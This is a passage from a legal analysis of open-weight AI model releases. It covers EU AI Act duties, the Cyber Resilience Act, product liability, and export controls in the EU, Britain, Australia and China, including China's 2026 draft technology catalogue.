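Some of these duties fit open weights poorly. The laboratory cannot monitor copies on other people's computers, and there is little point in guarding a file that anyone can download. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models therefore ends its security commitments for a model once the weights are public. A laboratory planning an open release has to do most of its compliance work before uploading the weights.

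The Act does not require providers to get permission before publishing a model, but the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The Commission could use that power to stop a release, but after the release it could only make the laboratory take down its own download page.

People who adapt the model rarely become providers. The guidelines set the threshold at more than a third of the computation used for the original model, so the threshold here is 10^26 operations. A company in Berlin that adds 9 × 10^25 operations and sells the result stays below it. But if the laboratory does not disclose its computation and the company cannot estimate it, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25. The company would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk, although its duties would cover only its own changes. Developers who want others to build on their models therefore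 have a good reason to publish how much computation they used.

The laboratory has these duties only if the release is commercial, however dangerous the model is, because a non-commercial release does not place the model on the market. That is an odd result for rules about large-scale harm, and it gives the Commission a strong reason to interpret "commercial activity" broadly when a model is this powerful.

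The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any organisation with a turnover below €500 million, so a non-profit with little revenue could still face a large fine. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

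The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the companies contacted had not published a summary of their training data, a duty that remains under the open-source exemption. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to be ready.

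### Cybersecurity rules and open-source stewards

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of digital products to build in security and fix vulnerabilities. According to BCLP, some provisions apply from September 2026 and the rest from December 2027. The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". A weight file on its own contains no instructions, so it may fall outside that definition, but a package of weights and the code that runs them is software.

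Whether this Act applies depends partly on monetisation. The European Commission explains that supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. Under the Act's recitals, open-source development by a non-profit is not commercial if the organisation spends all its earnings, after costs, on its non-profit goals. The California laboratory should therefore not have a manufacturer's duties under this Act, even if the Commission treats it as commercial under the AI Act.

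The laboratory would first have to show that its release is open-source software, which the Cyber Resilience Act defines as software with openly shared source code. If it publishes the code that runs the model but not the training code, a regulator could object that it has withheld part of the source code. The laboratory could answer that the weights serve as source code because they are the form in which people modify a model. No court has ruled on this.

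An organisation without a manufacturer's duties may still be an "open-source software steward", a legal person that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. Prighter's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Recital 19* lists hosting and managing the software among the forms of support. A laboratory that posts a model once and gives it no further support is probably not a steward, but one that maintains the code for running it for years while companies build on it could be. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that individuals cannot be stewards.

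Under the Cyber Resilience Act, open-source software stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, but they do not face fines. This is a sensible compromise for non-profits, and the AI Act has no equivalent.

### Liability for defects

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries and some other harm that their defective products cause to people, even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if the product's complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That could help people harmed by AI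 systems, whose errors are often hard to trace.

The directive treats software as a product regardless of how the manufacturer supplies it. According to the text reproduced by Lexaris, information and mere source code are not products. A developer sued over its weights could argue that they are information, like the contents of an e-book. That would be awkward for an American laboratory, since it supports classifying weights as technology under the EAR. The argument is also weak for a model packaged with running code, and the directive expressly treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

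The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer creates or supplies outside a commercial activity. Supplying software for a price, or for personal data used for more than security, compatibility or interoperability, counts as commercial. A recital adds that supply by non-profits should in principle not count as business-related, "unless such supply occurs in the course of a commercial activity". That exception is circular, but the general rule for non-profits favours the California laboratory more clearly than anything in the AI Act.

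If a laboratory releases a model outside a commercial activity, people harmed by a defect in it may still be able to sue a company that built a product on the model. Suppose a company in Berlin builds a health app on the model, and a defect in the model leads the app to recommend a dangerous dose. The Berlin company is liable for the defect, and the laboratory is not.

### Four releases compared

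Suppose four developers each publish a model's weights and the code to run it under Apache 2.0 after 9 December 2026. Each model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, and nobody collects personal data.

| Release | Commercial activity | AI Act duties | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A student's fine-tuned model | No | None | Does not apply | Does not apply |
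| A university's research model | Probably not | Probably none | Possibly a steward | Probably does not apply |
| A cloud company's free model | Yes | Copyright policy and training summary | Probably a manufacturer | Probably applies |
| A start-up's free model with paid hosting | Yes | The same, if the hosting is optional | Probably a manufacturer | Probably applies |

The student is a hobbyist who supplies one product once. The Blue Guide used to say that sales between consumers are generally not commercial. Cooley (2022) notes that the current edition dropped this, so an individual who sells things online has less protection than before. But the current edition still includes the line about occasional supplies by hobbyists. The student would also need far more computing power to count as the provider of a modified model.

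The university has a good case if it publishes the model with a paper and moves on to other research. The case weakens if it releases a new version every term, runs a support service for companies or developed the model for a spin-off that will sell it. A cautious university could write a copyright policy and publish a training summary anyway, which would meet the main duties that still apply under the exemption if a regulator later disagreed.

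The cloud company gives its model away for a business reason, to get more people to rent its computers. It keeps the AI Act exemption because users can run the model elsewhere, but it is probably liable for defects. It could argue that a free model which runs equally well on a rival's computers is not monetised and therefore falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. That argument is difficult to make because, under the Act's recitals, offering a platform through which a manufacturer monetises other services is a sign of commercial activity.

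The start-up's exemption under the AI Act depends on whether people can get the weights without paying for its hosting. If they can, the hosting is an optional service under the guidelines and the exemption applies. The start-up loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own paid platform. Even if the hosting is optional, there is some risk, because the recital mentions services provided "through a software platform" and a court could read those words to include optional hosting. The start-up would then have to prepare the technical documentation and inform companies that build on its model, but it could still release the model.

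## Export law outside the United States

Export law nearly always lets a company in Berlin that has met its duties under EU product law publish a model to people outside the EU, because the EU's control list has no entry for model weights. The British and Australian lists have none either. China has proposed an entry that would require a Chinese developer to get a licence for the first free release of a large model, although officials promise to grant the licence automatically.

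### The EU Dual-Use Regulation

Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, is the EU's counterpart to the EAR. It applies directly in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences and punish violations. Its definition of an export includes sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU and "making available in an electronic form" such items to people there. As in the United States, a transfer can count as an export even if nobody pays for it.

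The second part of that definition is stricter than the American rule, under which uploading a file to an American server is arguably not an export. A Berlin company that posts a file on a server in Frankfurt has probably already exported it if people in Nairobi can download it.

Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an export normally needs a licence only if Annex I lists the item. The annex largely copies lists agreed by international groups, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use items. The November 2025 revision of Annex I added quantum computers, chip-making equipment and some advanced chips, but neither the annex nor the Wassenaar lists include model weights. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the group is unlikely to add weights soon. An EU country could act alone, because the regulation lets member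 states control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights.

The EU's older entries on intrusion software and pathogens have the same codes as those in the American list and raise much the same questions. But the EU defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of "goods", whereas the EAR refer to "items". To classify weights as technology, a European lawyer would therefore have to treat the complete model as a good. The Court of Justice's ruling on downloaded software in *Software Incubator* gives some support for that, though the software in that case was supplied for a fee.

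### What counts as public in Europe

Two notes to Annex I exempt technology and software "in the public domain". The first note also exempts basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles and not primarily directed at a practical goal. The definition of "in the public domain" is close to that of "published" in section 734.7 of the EAR, but it adds that copyright restrictions don't take technology or software out of the public domain.

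A model whose licence bans redistribution is therefore in a better position in Europe, provided the ban rests on copyright. If copyright does not protect weights, the ban is only a contract term, and the export rules' wording on copyright may not cover it. A developer with weaker rights over its model could then face stricter export rules.

Published encryption software is also exempt in the EU, and its authors don't have to notify anyone.

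The exemption covers material that is already available, but making material available to people abroad is itself an export. If Annex I listed weights, a regulator could argue that the developer needed a licence for the first upload and that the exemption protected only people who shared the file afterwards.

A national authority can also require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. This power is much like the American is-informed letter. The notes on the public domain are part of the list, so on a literal reading they do not limit this power.

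### The Dutch bird flu case

The closest European case on first publication concerns the H5N1 bird flu virus. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, altered the virus and passed it between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, until it spread through the air. The team wanted to publish the work in the American journal *Science*, but the Dutch government insisted on an export licence because the EU's control list covers such viruses and the technology for producing them.

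Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest in April 2012 and received it within days. *Science* published the paper in June. Erasmus MC still went to court to establish that he had not needed a licence.

In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that the work was not basic scientific research, because the team had the practical aim of finding out how the virus could become airborne. It also held that the public-domain exemption did not apply. Other scientists had published the individual methods, but Fouchier's team had chosen and combined them in a way that produced new information.

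An appeal court in Amsterdam set the judgment aside in July 2015, essentially because Erasmus MC had received the licence and no longer had a legal interest in the dispute. It did not decide whether the paper had needed a licence. The district court's reasoning is therefore not binding, but no higher court has rejected it.

That reasoning would be bad for the developer of a specialised biological model. Suppose the Berlin company trains a model on public viral genomes, using published methods, and the weights meet the test for technology required to produce a listed virus. The weights would be new even though the data and methods were already public. A company that trains a model for drug designers would also find it hard to claim that it had no practical aim. An ordinary chatbot would not be affected, since it is not on the list.

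Fouchier would have faced fewer obstacles under the EAR, which exclude manuscripts submitted for publication. The EU regulation has no equivalent exclusion.

### Britain and Australia

In Britain, section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 bars ministers from making an order that prohibits or regulates "the making of information generally available to the public", unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than necessary. The same protection covers sharing public information and ordinary scientific communication. Parliament added the section after academics, including the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, campaigned against the original bill.

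The protection is limited because the minister who makes the order also decides whether the order is necessary. A court could still test the order against the right to freedom of expression. A challenger would also have to show that weights are "information", but the government would find it hard to deny this if it had listed them as technology.

Most of the British dual-use list comes from an older EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU, and section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002 does not limit that regulation. But Britain added its own controls on quantum technology and advanced chips in 2024 through an order under the 2002 Act. It would probably list model weights the same way, and section 8 would then require ministers to justify any effect on open releases. The US Export Control Reform Act does not require the Bureau of Industry and Security to do anything comparable.

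Under section 14A of Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012, publishing controlled military software or technology without approval is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The offence applies to publication by any means, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anything crossed a border. People may publish dual-use technology without a permit, but the defence minister can forbid a particular publication that would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations.

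A laboratory in Sydney would therefore need approval before publishing model weights for a military drone swarm, but not before publishing those of a general-purpose chatbot. The approval requirement is close to one that the US State Department claimed in 2015 was already implicit in its own regulations, but the Australian parliament wrote it explicitly into law.

### China's draft catalogue

China has kept a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence, since 2001. In 2020, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) recalls, it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American business. Before the present draft, the Commerce Ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models,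 open ones among them, according to a Reuters report discussed in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published Announcement 48, which contains a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence.

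The entry that matters most for open-weight releases has the code 266504X. As Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out from the annex, a large model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The entry restricts such a model's weights, key training checkpoints, source code and architecture design, along with techniques for faster training and use. Because it lists weights, Chinese lawyers would not need to ask whether a weight file is technology or software.

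The first test currently affects almost no one. ChinaTalk (2026), citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. But four models had passed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

The gap between the two tests comes from mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only a small part of its network for each token. Going by its name, the Alibaba model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses about 95 billion per token. Applying the formula from BIS's 2025 rule to the active parameters gives 6 × 9.5 × 10^10 = 5.7 × 10^11 operations per token of training data, so the developer would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A limit on parameters covers such a model however much data it was trained on, though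 ChinaTalk notes that a developer could deliberately stay just below two trillion. Alibaba may not want to do that, since The Straits Times reports that it is planning models of five to ten trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk points out that the draft names no ranking body and that a top-ten place on a single measure might be enough, even an indirect one such as how often people worldwide use the model. The test also seems to depend on when the weights are released. A model that nobody outside the company has tried has no public ranking, so a developer might avoid this test by posting the weights on the first day, but would not if it first offered the model through an API and the model climbed the leaderboards.

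As written, the parameter test would also cover adapted models. If a student in Shanghai fine-tunes Kimi K3, the result still has more than two trillion parameters, however little training the student added. The American entry 4E091 exempted small changes to published models. If the final Chinese catalogue has no such exemption, hobbyists could need licences for work that costs them a few hundred dollars.

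Separate entries depend on the training data. Models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category, and then offered as a service would be prohibited exports. Those trained on "important data" would be restricted. According to The Straits Times, important data broadly means information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exclusion for models in which such data make up no more than 0.1% of the total. To qualify, the developer must have taken security measures, the model must not reproduce the data, and the data must not have substantially improved core research capabilities in the field concerned. Important data that anyone can lawfully obtain do not count. A developer that trained on a large scrape of the Chinese internet may find any of this hard to prove.

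Some open models could also fall under entries that cover specific capabilities. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a prohibition on AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted instead. One model might well be able to both generate such code and find vulnerabilities, and its classification would make a large legal difference because only restricted technologies are eligible for easier licensing.

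### Server access and first releases

China's Commerce Ministry said the main question in applying the draft is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced the ministry's answers in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Answers foreign users through an API, app or website | No licence |
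| Supplies a "lightweight" version for users' own devices | No licence |
| Moves the weights to its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Shares weights that are already public | No licence |

This is nearly the reverse of the American letter to Anthropic, which restricted foreigners' use of hosted models. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the Chinese choice preserves leverage, because foreigners who use an API depend on a Chinese provider, while those who hold the weights do not. The ministry says it wants to keep AI safe while encouraging open source. The draft is consistent with both explanations, and both could be true.

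The exemption for lightweight versions could become a loophole, because a compressed model on a laptop is still a file of weights that the user can copy. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the ministry has not defined "lightweight". If the term covered any version small enough to run on a powerful home computer, a developer could give away much of a restricted model's ability without a licence.

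On the points in the last two rows of the table, the draft is stricter than the EAR, under which a first release from an American server seems to need no licence. The Chinese exclusion covers technology already in the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. The National Law Review stresses that a first release is not "already public", so the developer has to use the automatic licence.

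How much of a burden that is depends on procedures that do not yet exist. The ministry says open-source exports should be able to proceed almost as soon as the developer files. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam quotes from the South China Morning Post, finds it unclear what that will mean in practice. More importantly, the Indian Express points out that exports would still need a licence even if approval is automatic, and that the government could later narrow or withdraw the automatic route. The ministry could then block a particular release by withholding approval, without writing a new rule.

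### Registration before export

The registration requirement in Announcement 48 already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before exporting any technology in the draft, and they must do so until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes that put the technology's owner or controller outside China, and anything else the ministry specifies. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is in the draft.

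Registration does not require approval, but the exporter must file details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected value of the export. An open-weight developer cannot name its recipients and expects no payment. However, ChinaTalk notes that exporters must also describe exports made without a contract, a requirement that may be meant to cover open-sourcing.

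Developers have found a way to comply. State media reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Token Runner adds that MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange much the same the next day. This was within a week of the announcement, so registration does not seem to have delayed them for long. It is weaker evidence about licences, because two prominent companies are likely to be processed quickly in the first week of a new system.

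The rule on changes of ownership is aimed at companies that move abroad. ChinaTalk connects it to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to be bought by Meta. A Chinese security review later led to the deal's reversal. A developer that wanted to avoid the catalogue by moving to Singapore and publishing from there would now have to register the move.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, defended the draft and its treatment of open source but announced no changes. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft as a proposal. For now, a Chinese developer of a very large model must register an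 open release but does not need a licence under the new entries. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for developers to rush out models before the final version, because it will not cover models that are already public.

### Whether a free release is a technology export

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and on China's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export. Those regulations define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside by "trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation". Someone who posts weights for public download is not obviously doing any of these.

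A free release arguably falls outside the ordinary meaning of the definition, because the developer sells nothing, invests in nothing and has no partner. The normal licensing procedure is also designed for a deal between two parties, but a developer does not negotiate with the people who download its model. According to the National Law Review, an exporter of restricted technology obtains a letter of intent before negotiating in substance or signing, and then applies for the export licence.

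However, the regulations' examples include patent licences, transfers of trade secrets and technical services, and end with a general reference to other means of transfer. None of the examples requires a fee. Jincheng Tongda & Neal conclude that handing over weights can be an export even when the developer keeps all its intellectual property, because the recipient gains the ability to use the technology. They are discussing a commercial customer, but an open licence gives the public the same ability. "Economic and technical cooperation" can also be free of charge, since China uses agreements with that name to give grants to poorer countries.

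The ministry in effect treats open-sourcing as an export. Its test is whether the technology leaves China, and it doesn't specify how. An automatic licence for open-sourcing would also be pointless if open-sourcing were not an export. DeepSeek and MiniMax acted on the same view when they registered. The ministry is probably right about a company that gives away weights and sells hosting, since the free release is part of its business. The argument is weaker for the student in Shanghai, who has no business. The EU's test of commercial activity would probably exclude the student, and the words "trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation" could support a similar exclusion in China. But developers have little reason to contest the definition while the licence is automatic.

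### China's Export Control Law

China's second system, the Export Control Law of 2020, avoids this problem. It governs dual-use and military items, including technology. It covers any transfer of a controlled item from China to another country, and any supply of one by a Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreigner. The definition does not mention trade. The law covers a Chinese engineer who hands a controlled file to a foreign colleague, whether they are in Shanghai or Singapore.

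The law therefore reaches further than the catalogue, but only for items that the law controls. Akin points out that neither of the catalogue's legal bases belongs to the dual-use system, so adding weights to the catalogue would not bring them under the Export Control Law. When the law was in its final stages, some legislators suggested that it should also cover source code and algorithms, according to *防技術外流 陸推出口管制法* in the Taiwanese newspaper 工商時報.

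The government could act without issuing a new list. The law allows temporary controls on unlisted goods, technologies and services for up to two years. It also requires a permit for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, should know, or has been told by the authorities that the item may endanger national security or be used for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The ministry could use either power to stop the release of a single model, much as BIS could with a letter.

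China's commerce ministry has already written a rule on publication under the country's export control law. In October 2025 it put technology for mining and processing rare earths under control, and it counted gifts, exhibitions, teaching and joint research as exports. Technology already in the public domain was exempt, but anyone who disclosed controlled technology to the public without permission faced penalties. China suspended the rule a month later, for a year, as part of a trade truce with the United States. A similar rule for model weights would apply whether or not a free release counts as trade, and the developer would have no automatic licence unless the ministry chose to offer one.
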